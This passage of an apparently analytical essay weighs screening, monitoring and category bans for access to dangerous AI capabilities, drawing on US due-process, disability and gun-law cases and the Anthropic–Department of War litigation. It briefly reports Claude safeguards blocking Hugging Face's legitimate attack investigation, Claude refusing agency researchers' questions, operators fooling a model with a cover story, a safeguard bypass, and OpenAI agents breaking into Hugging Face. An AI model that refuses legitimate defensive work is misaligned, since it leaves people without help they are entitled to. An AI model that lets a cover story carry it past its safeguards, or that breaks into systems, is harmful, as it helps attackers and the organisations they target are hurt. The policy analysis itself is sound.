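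Some evidence suggests that the useful signals appear only once people are using the system. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that technical skill no longer separated high-risk from low-risk actors, who now differed in how they orchestrated the work. A certificate or a test of competence would not reveal that difference. However, the analysis covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, so it can't show how many misusers the company missed.

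Monitoring can catch people who deceive the model, though its main drawback is that it may do so only after they have caused harm. The GTG-1002 operators fooled the model with a cover story. The sustained pace of their attack eventually exposed them, but by then they had already broken into several organisations. Some detection also depends on luck or outside help. OpenAI (2025) found accounts potentially linked to North Korean hackers after a tip from an industry partner.

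Monitoring also sometimes flags defenders as attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on Claude models blocked some of Hugging Face's work to investigate the attack, misclassifying it as an attempt to exploit a flaw. The company turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In October, a security researcher who had published work on taking control of his Samsung television said that OpenAI had closed his account for "Cyber Abuse". He denied using its models to look for flaws. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* notes that OpenAI had not confirmed which activity caused the closure, so it is unclear whether this was a false alarm.

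No published study compares screening with monitoring on the same group of AI users. Indirect evidence favours monitoring as a predictor. The gun-removal orders respond to specific alarming behaviour, and both GTG-1002 and the virus researchers were discovered through their requests to a model. But monitoring needs records. The platform behind the virus request sent its traffic through a service that kept no data, so the content could not be reviewed later. Exempting trusted customers from data retention therefore removes some of the evidence needed to check whether that trust was justified.

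Screening is still useful, mainly because it ties conduct to a person. After Anthropic banned the operator of that platform in May, he returned within days, and within weeks he was using subscriptions registered to new identities. If he had needed a verified person and institution each time, returning would have been slower and more expensive.

Neither method can do much about someone with a clean record who intends harm and needs only one answer. In biology, that answer could be the missing step in making a pathogen more dangerous, and they could save it and work offline.

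## Whether people may be refused for the group they belong to

Under the cost model, banning a whole class of people can be the best policy even when more than 99.9% of its members are harmless. Those members may still object that the ban is unfair to them, however much safer it makes everyone else. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a claim to be judged on their own conduct, not on what others like them do.
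2. A category ban refuses people without considering their conduct.
3. The ban therefore wrongs every member of the class who poses no danger.

A great enough danger might justify banning the whole group anyway, as an epidemic can justify quarantining people who turn out to be healthy. The group's harmless members would still have a complaint, and the authority would need to give them a better reason than convenience.

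Most of the dispute is about the first premise. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, discuss a college admissions officer who discards an application because the applicant's name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. Nearly everyone thinks the officer wrongs the applicant. But someone can condemn racial profiling without believing that every classification wrongs somebody.

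### Schauer's objection

Schauer, who defended imperfect rules in his 1991 article, attacks the first premise in his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He discusses laws against owning pit bulls, which some dog owners call "canine racism". Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) cites a Humane Society report that pit bulls accounted for 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987, although they made up only 1% of American dogs. On those figures, a pit bull was about 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone. Yet pit bulls killed only about four people a year, so almost all of them were harmless, which shows that a generalisation can be useful evidence even when it is false of nearly every member of a class.

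Schauer also argues that assessing people individually still involves generalising, because all evidence is a matter of probability. Suppose a reviewer approves a penetration tester because she holds a professional certificate. He hasn't seen her work, so he is relying on the belief that people with that certificate usually know the job and do it honestly. If he approves her because she works for a well-known firm, he is generalising about the firm's employees. Even if he had watched her work for a year, he would have to generalise from what she did then to what she will do with a working exploit.

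If Schauer is right, nobody is ever judged purely as an individual. A licence then differs from a category ban mainly because the reviewer uses more and narrower classes. That may make the licence more accurate, but its supporters would need evidence of this, and they couldn't claim that it is fairer in principle.

Schauer doesn't defend every generalisation. A ban on people born in March, for example, would have no statistical basis. *Generalizing Disability*, a review of the book, describes him as holding that classification is inevitable and *can* be desirable. That view leaves open whether a particular ban is desirable.

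### What individual treatment requires

Several philosophers accept that generalisation is unavoidable and look for a narrower meaning of individual treatment. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whose definition Munch and Knudsen quote, thinks we treat people as individuals when we use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. A reviewer could then consider an applicant's nationality, but would also have to consider her work history if it was available. The duty depends on what the authority can easily find out, so a company that knows only an email address has little choice but to generalise, while one that has collected a passport, references and a year of usage records should consider them.

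Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also allows generalisation but bases the duty to treat people as individuals on respect for their autonomy. He objects that Lippert-Rasmussen describes only a general duty to handle evidence carefully. A buyer who judges a used car by its make and ignores its service record also breaches that duty, but he doesn't wrong the car. People differ from cars because they choose what to do. On this view, the admissions officer goes wrong by treating the applicant's group as decisive evidence of how he will choose to behave. The philosopher David Wasserman similarly objects to reasoning that ignores a person's "capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past".

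Munch and Knudsen think autonomy isn't quite the right focus, because locking someone up violates his autonomy without necessarily ignoring his individuality. They argue that we should treat people as agents, and in the right capacity. Groups such as companies can form intentions and act on them, unlike groups such as races and genders, although belonging to a race or gender affects how people are treated. When an employee acts for her company, judging the company's intentions can be the right way to treat her.

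An intelligence officer who applies for AI access on his agency's orders is acting for the agency, so a reviewer who refuses him because of its record isn't ignoring his autonomy as an individual. A private citizen of the same country acts only for herself, and a reviewer can't tell from her nationality what she intends.

Moreau instead argues in *Faces of Inequality* that discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as equals, for example by unfairly subordinating them or leaving them without a good they need to be the equals of others. On this view, some bans would be much worse than others, even if all of them ignored individual conduct to the same degree.

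I think Schauer refutes the first premise as stated, because no reviewer can judge people on their conduct alone. But his argument doesn't refute the weaker premise that an authority shouldn't treat membership of a class as final when it could easily get better evidence about the person. Meeting that standard doesn't always require a full licensing scheme, because a presumption that the person can rebut would often be enough.

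### Four possible bans

**Minors.** Age limits are the easiest of these bans to defend. According to a Case Western Reserve University guide to business, law and policy, some twelve-year-olds could drive a car reasonably well, but it may not be worth testing all of them when most would fail. Age limits also spread their burden unusually evenly, since everyone is young once and the ban ends on a known date. Minors also have a weaker complaint that a ban restricts their autonomy, because the law already treats their choices as less than fully their own. But if software companies have publicly credited a seventeen-year-old with finding serious flaws, that record is better evidence of her competence than her age is. Few minors could show such a record, so reviewing the exceptions would take little work.

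A ban on foreign nationals does badly even by Schauer's standards. About 96% of the world's population is foreign to the United States, so a reviewer learns almost nothing about an applicant from knowing they are foreign. Most people also don't choose their nationality and can't quickly change it. Moreau points out that governments can use country of origin as a stand-in for religion or race, and so treat people differently because of their faith.

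A government could defend the ban without predicting anyone's behaviour, because it can arrest a citizen who misuses a model but may never be able to arrest someone in a country that refuses to extradite. That is a reasonable concern about people abroad, but it doesn't explain why the June 2026 order also covered foreigners living in the United States, whom American police could arrest as easily as citizens.

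**People with a computer-crime conviction.** The second premise is partly false for this group, because a court has found each member guilty of something relevant. Most of the objections to a nationality ban therefore don't apply. The fairness problem is that the ban is based on one act and ignores everything the person has done since. Someone convicted at nineteen of breaking into a school's network may have spent the next twenty years defending hospitals, and Wasserman's point about diverging from one's past applies to him. Much of this complaint would be answered if the ban ended after a fixed period, or if he could overcome it with evidence of his later work. American gun law, by contrast, imposes long-lasting prohibitions for some convictions.

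**People without an employer.** The case for this ban is that nobody supervises a freelancer or shares responsibility for what she does. That is true of each freelancer, not just of freelancers on average, though it isn't evidence of bad intent. Munch and Knudsen's account gives some support for treating her differently from an employee, because an employee applies as part of a company whose controls the reviewer can assess. But if supervision is the concern, the freelancer should be able to offer a substitute, such as working under a client's security team or accepting closer monitoring. Under a ban that ignores such offers, the decision depends on her formal employment status rather than on whether she can be supervised.

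### The rise and retreat of irrebuttable presumptions

American courts briefly made something like the fairness argument part of constitutional law. The cases concerned *irrebuttable presumptions*, which are assumptions about a class that no member is allowed to disprove.

In *Vlandis v. Kline* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Connecticut's tuition rules for its state university. The state charged nonresidents more, and permanently classed a married student as a nonresident if her legal address was outside Connecticut when she applied. Margaret Kline had applied from California, then married a lifelong Connecticut resident and moved there. She had a home and a driving licence in the state and was registered to vote there, but none of this could change her status. She had to pay $625 for her second semester, while a resident paid $175.

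The Court ruled that Connecticut had denied her due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because the state's presumption was "not necessarily or universally true" and the state had reasonable ways to find out where a student lived. The Court relied on *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), in which it had refused to let Illinois assume that all unmarried fathers were unfit parents because it was "more convenient to presume than to prove". Connecticut could still charge nonresidents more, and could require new residents to wait a reasonable period before paying the lower rate.

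The next year, in *Cleveland Board of Education v. LaFleur* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to pregnant teachers. Cleveland made them take unpaid leave five months before the expected birth, and Chesterfield County in Virginia required at least four. The medical experts disagreed about much else, but all agreed that the ability to keep working during pregnancy varied from woman to woman. The Court held that administrative convenience alone couldn't justify the rules, because the school boards could ask each teacher for a doctor's certificate, as they already did when teachers wanted to return.

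Justice Lewis Powell agreed that the teachers should win but worried that this reasoning would require courts to strike down most laws. Almost every law classifies people, and hardly any classification is true of everyone it covers.

The U.S. Supreme Court retreated in *Weinberger v. Salfi* (1975). A widow could not claim certain Social Security benefits unless her marriage had lasted at least nine months, a rule Congress had adopted to deter sham marriages. Mrs Salfi's husband had seemed healthy when they married, but he had a heart attack within a month and died less than six months after the wedding. The Court upheld the rule. It warned that extending the earlier cases this far would make them a "virtual engine of destruction" for ordinary legislation. It held that Congress needed only a rational basis for thinking that the rule would prevent abuse and that the cost and difficulty of individual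 decisions justified its imprecision. Justice Potter Stewart, who had written the opinions in both *Vlandis* and *LaFleur*, joined the majority.

The Court distinguished the earlier cases. *Stanley* and *LaFleur* concerned family life, which the Constitution protects more strongly than a claim to public money. In *Vlandis*, Connecticut had claimed to be concerned with residence but refused to consider evidence of it. The Social Security rule set an objective condition, and Mrs Salfi was free to show that she met it. In 1976 the Court also upheld a Massachusetts law that made state police officers retire at fifty, and *The Burger Court's "Newest" Equal Protection* concluded that the doctrine was finished.

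A federal minimum age for using a dangerous model would probably survive the test in *Salfi*. An applicant would have a better chance of successfully challenging a ban that depended on race or restricted a right that the Constitution strongly protects. These cases limit only governments, so an applicant whom Anthropic refuses can't rely on them.

### Direct threat

Congress can require individual assessment even where the Constitution doesn't, and it has done so for disability. The U.S. Supreme Court's *School Bd. of Nassau County, Fla. v. Arline* (1987) concerned Gene Arline, a Florida primary-school teacher whose school board dismissed her after her third relapse of tuberculosis in two years, "not because she had done anything wrong". She sued under a 1973 law against disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.

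The Court accepted that some people with contagious diseases endanger others, but held that this didn't justify denying the law's protection to all of them. To decide whether Arline was qualified to teach, the trial court had to make findings about how the disease spreads, how long she would be infectious, how serious the harm could be and how likely she was to cause it. It should normally defer to the reasonable medical judgements of public health officials. Nobody had made the necessary findings, even though the school board had held a hearing before dismissing her, so the Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether she was safe.

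The later Americans with Disabilities Act uses a similar test for a "direct threat". The employment rule, reproduced by the LSU Law Center, requires employers to assess the person's *present* ability to do the job safely, based on current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. Under guidance published by Corada, employers must identify the specific risk and, if the person has a mental disability, the behaviour that would create the threat, so a diagnosis alone isn't enough.

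This test suits decisions to expel AI users better than decisions to admit them. A company that has seen a customer attack a hospital's network can identify the behaviour, the potential harm and how soon it might happen. It usually knows nothing comparable about a new applicant, because no test detects malicious intent the way a culture detects tuberculosis. If 1 in 10,000 applicants would misuse the AI, and the company had to show that each person it refused posed a significant risk, it would have to admit almost everyone.

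The company could reply that the severity of the harm also counts, so even a tiny chance of an engineered pandemic is significant. But then almost every applicant for a dangerous biology model would count as a direct threat, and assessing them individually would have nearly the same result as a ban. The test works best when some people are visibly more dangerous than others.

### Bias in case-by-case decisions

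Individual assessment can also hide discrimination that an open ban would reveal. The admissions officer in Munch and Knudsen's example reviews applications one at a time. If he rejects the applicant because of the name and gives no reason, nobody else may ever learn why. A published rule against the applicant's racial group would expose the college to public anger and a lawsuit.

*LaFleur* shows how an open rule can expose bad motives. Because Cleveland had a written policy, the teachers could sue and ask where it came from. The superintendent in office when the board adopted it testified that the board partly wanted to spare pregnant teachers embarrassment in front of giggling children. The board had chosen the end of the fourth month because that was when a teacher "began to show". If the board had instead let each headteacher decide whether a pregnant woman seemed fit to work, the same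 prejudice could have removed the same teachers, and each decision would have looked like a judgement about one woman's health.

The Supreme Court considered a discretionary licence of this kind in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required the owners of laundries in wooden buildings to get permission from the city's supervisors, and the ordinance didn't mention race. The supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved nearly all the others, about 80 people. These totals were convincing evidence of discrimination, though any single refusal would have proved little.

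A reviewer at an AI company who distrusts Chinese surnames could reject applicants who have them for "risk considerations", and the applicants and the reviewer's manager might not notice a pattern. Publishing approval rates by nationality and type of applicant would help outsiders detect it, although rates can differ between groups for legitimate reasons. Auditors could also submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. Requiring written reasons would give rejected applicants something to challenge, but a biased reviewer can usually give a reason that sounds legitimate.

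Openly stated categories can still hide bias if officials choose a neutral-looking one because of whom it will exclude, but everyone can at least read the rule and see whom it covers. Critics of the June order could point to the Canadians and Britons it shut out within hours, whereas a pattern of unpublicized refusals might take years to find.

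## Who must prove what, and how strongly

Outsiders can challenge a biased refusal more easily when the authority has to produce evidence for it. American law has five common standards for how strong such evidence must be.

| Standard | Roughly what it requires | A decision that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that suggest wrongdoing | A police officer briefly stops someone in the street |
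| Probable cause | A fair probability, based on facts | Police arrest someone |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | A court awards damages for a broken contract |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | A court commits someone to a mental hospital indefinitely |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Near certainty | A jury convicts someone of a crime |

### Choosing a standard by the cost of mistakes

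The U.S. Supreme Court explained how to choose among the top three standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals for years when police arrested him for threatening his mother, and she asked a court to commit him indefinitely. He admitted he was mentally ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous. He wanted the state to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, while the Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough.

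The Court compared how much harm each kind of mistake would do and who would suffer it. In a dispute over money, the two sides share the risk of error about equally. In a criminal trial, society takes almost all of the risk and accepts that some guilty people will go free. Someone facing indefinite confinement has much more to lose from a mistake than the state does, so the Court held that a preponderance was too weak and required clear and convincing evidence.

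The Court stopped short of the criminal standard for several reasons. Doctors and relatives keep watching a patient and can get a mistaken commitment corrected, and a mentally ill person who goes free without treatment isn't clearly better off. A criminal jury decides whether someone did a particular thing, whereas psychiatrists have to interpret symptoms and predict behaviour. The Court doubted that a state could ever prove future danger beyond reasonable doubt. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, argues that the Court should have required the criminal standard anyway and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion for experts and legislators to address.

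Let F be the harm from wrongly acting against someone and M the harm from wrongly leaving them alone. Acting does less expected harm when the probability that the person is dangerous is above F / (F + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the preponderance standard. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is about 91%.

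In the cost model for AI access, a false refusal costs $1,000. If a false approval costs $10 million, a reviewer who follows the formula refuses anyone whose probability of misuse is above about 1 in 10,000, a threshold far below reasonable suspicion. The assumed share of misusers among all applicants is also 1 in 10,000, so if a false approval cost any more than $10 million, the reviewer would refuse an applicant without any evidence about her.

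*Addington* therefore gives a refused AI applicant little help. She loses far less than a man locked in a hospital, and she can often apply again, while nobody can take back a working exploit or a recipe for a pathogen. But besides comparing the harms of wrong decisions, the Court thought that a standard of proof expresses how much a society values individual liberty. It also admitted that no studies had tested how well jurors understand the differences between standards.

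### One thin file, decided twice

Suppose an independent security tester applies to a government licensing office for access to a model that writes exploits. Her file contains a genuine passport, an eight-month-old website, a reference from a client who doesn't answer the phone, and a screenshot of a bug-bounty profile that is under a nickname but that she says is hers. The office finds nothing against her.

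If the applicant had to show that she probably does legitimate security work, she would fail, since her documents could come from an honest beginner or from an impostor who spent a weekend preparing them. Anthropic might well reject her too, because it warns applicants that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough and prefers sources it can check independently.

If the office has to show that she would probably misuse the model, she wins on the same papers.

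| Strength of evidence required | She must show legitimate work | The office must show danger |
|---|---|---|
| A few specific facts | Probably approved | Approved |
| More likely than not | Refused | Approved |
| Clear and convincing | Refused | Approved |

If the office bears the burden of proof, the standard of proof matters only once the office has some evidence against an applicant. Suppose a former client reports that an applicant kept copies of its passwords after a job. The office could refuse her on reasonable suspicion, but it probably couldn't meet a preponderance-of-the-evidence standard until somebody had checked the client's story.

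The office could also split the burden of proof. The applicant would first prove her identity and give a plausible reason for access, and the office would then have to approve her unless it had a specific reason for concern that it could state. This would let in more honest beginners than the first rule, but also more impostors, so it suits capabilities whose misuse would be harmful but not catastrophic.

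### Evidence about a class and evidence about a person

To justify banning a class of uses, an authority needs evidence that answering such requests does more harm than good. To justify banning a class of people, it also needs evidence that they are riskier than others or harder to hold to account. Neither kind of evidence is enough to show that a particular applicant is dangerous.

Capability evaluations, such as AISI's tests of whether models can break into simulated networks, provide evidence about a model. They can support restricting exploit development for everyone, but they can't identify which customers are criminals. Uplift trials come closer to providing evidence about a class of people. Researchers give one group access to a model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how well they perform a task. If the model helps biology novices greatly and specialists hardly at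 all, that is a reason to worry about novices in particular. But this is only evidence of what novices could do, and most of them don't want to hurt anyone.

Incident records can be evidence about a category or about a person. Ten attacks by students don't justify a ban on students until somebody has worked out how many students use the model and how often other people attack. But a reliable record that one student attacked a hospital is a good reason to refuse that student access. Account conduct is mostly evidence about a person, provided the account holder was the one typing.

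Officials sometimes have evidence about a whole category of technology when they need evidence about a particular company. In February and March 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In its four-page justification, the department argued, among other things, that AI models are opaque and a supplier could hide weaknesses in them. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other company's. It still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic, largely because the company had criticised it in public. The court ruled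 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a parallel designation under a different statute in September. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges required only that the Secretary of War's finding be reasonable. They relied on evidence specific to Anthropic. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

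The two courts had the same underlying record but applied different tests. The statute in California concerned sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covered "any person" and, on the majority's reading, required no malice. The government therefore had less to prove in Washington, where it won. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case and that the case was still open in November.

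### Acting before the proof exists

A new model may be ready for release before anyone has good evidence of either kind. The precautionary argument is that an authority should restrict the model anyway if the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible. A new capability has no incident record, and waiting for one could mean waiting for the first engineered epidemic. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments accepted a version of this argument for the environment, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

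Critics reply that refusing access is risky too. If hospitals can't use a model to find the flaws in their systems, attackers may find them first, and nobody can prove in advance that this won't happen. A rule against any action not proven safe would forbid both releasing the model and withholding it. Sunstein has made this objection to the precautionary principle in general. Putting the burden of proof on applicants also leaves the authority with little reason to collect evidence that might end the restriction.

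The critics are right that precaution can't settle which risk to take. But it is a good reason not to require a record of incidents before restricting a capability that could kill millions. A time limit would partly address the worry about incentives. For example, the restriction could lapse after ninety days unless the authority had produced a capability evaluation or an uplift trial to support it.

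Courts already make allowances for urgency. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

### What a government would owe a refused user

Under the US Constitution, a person can demand fair procedure only if the government is depriving her of life, liberty or property. An applicant for a may-issue licence will usually struggle to show this, because courts don't treat a benefit that officials are free to refuse as her property. A shall-issue licence entitles anyone who meets the criteria to access, so an applicant has a much stronger claim. An existing customer might rely on a contract, as Legion LegalTech did in its lawsuit over the June order, but no court ruled on that claim.

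A public label can also create a protected interest if it deprives someone of a legal right. The Defense Department put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on a list of "Chinese military companies", which hurt its reputation and barred it from certain federal contracts. In *Hesai Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the department owed Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before listing it. A public register of people barred from advanced AI might also create a protected interest, but a private refusal probably wouldn't.

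People covered by a general ban have weaker procedural rights than people refused a licence. American courts don't normally require the government to hold individual hearings before it adopts a rule covering a large class of people. Foreigners abroad usually can't invoke the Constitution.

When somebody does have a protected interest, courts decide what procedure the government owes them by weighing three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge received disability benefits and had the continuing burden of showing that he was disabled. A state agency reviewed his questionnaire and medical reports, told him it thought his disability had ended, and invited more evidence. He disputed the finding by letter, and the government stopped the payments. The Court rejected his argument that the government should have held a hearing first.

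In weighing the private interest, the Court thought a disabled worker would probably need benefits less than someone on welfare, for whom it had earlier required a hearing before payments stopped. An applicant refused access to a high-risk AI capability can usually still use ordinary models, so her interest is even weaker. A business that loses a model it already depends on has a stronger interest. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint.

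*The risk of a mistake, and how far more procedure would reduce it.* Eldridge's case depended on routine medical reports, which he could answer in writing. An applicant for AI access can answer doubts about a passport or a company registration in the same way. If the reviewer suspects that she is lying about her work, a conversation may be more useful, but only if she knows what the suspicion is. In the California case, notice could have prevented a mistake. The Department of War believed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic couldn't, and the court found that the company could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if asked.

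The government's interest includes cost. The Court thought that a hearing for every benefit recipient who wanted one would cost more than it was worth, and an office with thousands of AI applicants could make the same argument. The office might also worry that giving detailed reasons would help impostors or expose intelligence sources, although *Hesai* requires disclosure only of unclassified material.

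On these factors, a court would probably require something like this:

| | Applicant entitled to a licence if she qualifies | User whose access the government revokes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | With the refusal | Before access ends, unless the case is urgent |
| Reasons | Enough for her to correct a mistake | The reasons and the unclassified evidence |
| Hearing | A written reply | A written reply first, and a fuller hearing later if her honesty is in dispute |
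| Appeal | To another official, then to a court | The same, but faster |

The government needs a specific reason to act before explaining why. Garcia contrasted Hesai's case with the seizure of a yacht, whose owner could have sailed it away if warned. A general appeal to national security wasn't enough, and Hesai didn't have to show that its reply would have changed the result.

Users still can't count on winning. Five weeks later, the same appeals court found that the Department of War had skipped mandatory steps before excluding Anthropic, but it treated the failure as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). It also rejected Anthropic's constitutional due process claim (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The California court had accepted such a claim in August because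 the department had given Anthropic no notice or chance to reply and had shown no urgent reason to skip either.

### What a company owes

The Constitution restrains governments, so a private AI company can generally refuse an applicant without a hearing or an explanation. Courts may make an exception if officials effectively made the decision. This could matter for Anthropic's Specialized tier, where the US government takes part in the review, but it isn't clear how much official involvement would be enough.

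Anthropic emails applicants a decision or a request for more information. In its programme rules, it doesn't promise to give reasons, and the only remedy it describes is to reapply after seven days. Reapplying is quick, but it helps only applicants who can work out why their first application failed.

Other laws may help her more. A customer can sue a company that breaks a contractual promise of access, though this is hard when the contract gives the company sole discretion. Federal civil rights law forbids private companies to refuse contracts because of race. If a company rejects her because of a commercial background report, American credit-reporting law generally requires it to tell her and name the agency that supplied the report, so she can dispute errors.

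European data protection law is more useful to her. The General Data Protection Regulation generally lets people in the European Union obtain the personal data a company holds on them and have mistakes corrected. It also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, the person can usually ask for human review and contest the outcome. Losing a tool she needs for her job might count as a significant effect, but this protection doesn't apply if a human reviewer genuinely made the decision.

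Legislators could require companies to give rejected applicants for AI licences specific reasons, or explain how to get those reasons, as American lenders already must for rejected borrowers. An honest applicant who had submitted too little evidence could then supply the missing evidence.

### The June order under these tests

The June 2026 order had weak evidence behind it. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found was evidence about a model, not about foreign nationals, so it might have justified restricting the model or a type of request. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled, although the regulation he cited addresses the danger of such uses. Mayer Brown adds that the letter didn't identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop or produce. AISI, which was testing the models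 for safety at the time, was among the users who lost access.

Anthropic had to apply for a licence without knowing what it had to disprove. Export law gave it little procedural protection, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. The Constitution still applies, and the California court held in August that following a statute doesn't excuse the government from due process. Under the *Mathews* test, Anthropic had a large interest at stake. The risk of a mistake was also considerable, since outside specialists disputed the danger as soon as they saw the research.

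The government's best argument is urgency. Anthropic couldn't have hidden the model, as an owner could hide a yacht from seizure, but if attackers were already using the bypass, each day of discussion would have given them more time. If officials really spent hours raising the problem first, Anthropic had some chance to respond. But if it had ninety minutes and no description of the threat, as a person at the company said, it had hardly any notice.

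Urgency is a much better excuse for the first evening than for the eighteen days the order lasted. In that time, the department could have given Anthropic the unclassified evidence and considered a written reply while keeping the models offline. Anthropic's customers would have had a weaker claim to this process, because the letter was addressed to Anthropic and courts often treat the losses that such an order causes third parties as indirect.

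## Prohibited groups and personal danger in American gun law

The people who lost Claude Fable 5 in June had little constitutional protection, because no court has recognised a right to use an AI model. Americans have a constitutional right to own guns, so their courts have had to decide when a government may disarm a whole class of people and when it must first show that a particular person is dangerous.

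### Nine prohibited classes

The Gun Control Act of 1968 lists classes of people who may not possess a gun or ammunition. Congress has since extended the list to nine classes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026). Anyone in one of these classes who possesses a gun can get up to 15 years in prison. Congress later wrote a similar list of people who may not handle dangerous pathogens.

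| Class | What puts somebody in it |
|---|---|
| People convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | A conviction |
| People convicted of a domestic-violence misdemeanour | A conviction |
| People under certain domestic-violence restraining orders | A court order, after a hearing |
| People committed to a mental institution or formally found mentally incompetent | A decision by a court or similar body |
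| People dishonourably discharged from the armed forces | A military sentence |
| Fugitives from justice | Running from a prosecution |
| People who have renounced US citizenship | Their own formal act |
| Foreigners in the country illegally or, with exceptions, on temporary visas | Immigration status |
| Unlawful users of a controlled drug, and addicts | Using the drug |

For most prohibited groups, the ban applies to a person only after a court or another official body has made a decision about him, though not always about whether he is dangerous. The ban on drug users applies without any such decision.

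The group usually called felons is defined by the longest sentence a judge could have imposed, so it includes even someone who got probation if the maximum was more than a year. Congress exempted antitrust violations and similar business offences, which suggests that it didn't think every serious crime made a person dangerous with a gun.

### Heller, Bruen and Rahimi

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Washington's near-total ban on handguns. It held that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to keep a gun at home for self-defence, regardless of militia service. But it called bans on gun possession by felons and the mentally ill "presumptively lawful" with very little explanation, and lower courts have argued about that phrase ever since.

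*New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) concerned licences to carry a concealed handgun. New York gave an unrestricted licence only to applicants who showed "proper cause", which its courts took to mean a need for protection that ordinary people don't have. Two men whom nobody considered dangerous had failed that test. The Court held that New York couldn't require people to show such a need to carry a gun for ordinary self-defence.

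The decision ruled out may-issue licences based on a showing of need, but not licensing itself. The Court indicated that the 43 states with shall-issue licences could keep requiring background checks and safety courses, because those tests leave officials little to decide. It also warned that a state could abuse even a shall-issue licence by making applicants wait too long or charging them too much.

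*Bruen* also changed how courts judge gun laws. If the Second Amendment's text covers what someone wants to do, the Constitution presumptively protects it, and the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. Much of the evidence for that tradition is two centuries old. The historical law the government cites doesn't have to be identical to the modern one, but it should restrict people for similar reasons and in similar ways.

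The Court applied this test to a prohibited class in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024). Zackey Rahimi had assaulted his girlfriend in a car park and fired a gun as she ran away. A Texas court found that he was a credible threat to her safety and put him under a restraining order, which made it a federal crime for him to have a gun. Eight of the nine justices upheld the ban as it applied to him. They compared it with early laws that made people who threatened violence post a bond and punished those who used weapons to terrify the public.

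The ban on Rahimi having guns was easy to defend because a judge had found that he personally was a threat, and because the ban would last only as long as the restraining order. The same law also allows the government to disarm someone under an order that contains no finding of danger, but the Court didn't decide whether that is constitutional. It rejected the government's broader argument that it may disarm anyone who isn't "responsible", because the term was too vague.

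### The marijuana user's gun

Ali Hemani had no such finding against him. FBI agents searched his family's home near Dallas in 2022 because they suspected the family of terrorism-related activities. He handed over a gun, showed the agents some marijuana and told them he used it about every other day. More than six months later, prosecutors charged him with possessing the gun as an unlawful drug user. They brought no terrorism charge, and they didn't claim that he was an addict, that drugs had ever made him dangerous or that he had done anything with the gun except keep it at home.

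In *United States v. Hemani* (2026), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed on 18 June that the prosecution was unconstitutional. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion for seven of them rested on the breadth of the government's theory, which was that anyone who regularly uses a controlled drug other than as prescribed loses the right to a gun, whatever the drug, the dose or its effect on the user. At the hearing, the justices tested this theory with the examples of a husband who takes his wife's sleeping pills and a student who borrows a friend's Adderall before exams, both of whom it would bar from having a gun.

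To meet *Bruen*'s test, the government compared drug users with the "habitual drunkards" of early American law. Some states jailed drunkards as vagrants or sent them to workhouses. Others let courts appoint guardians for them or commit them to asylums, or required them to post bonds for good behaviour.

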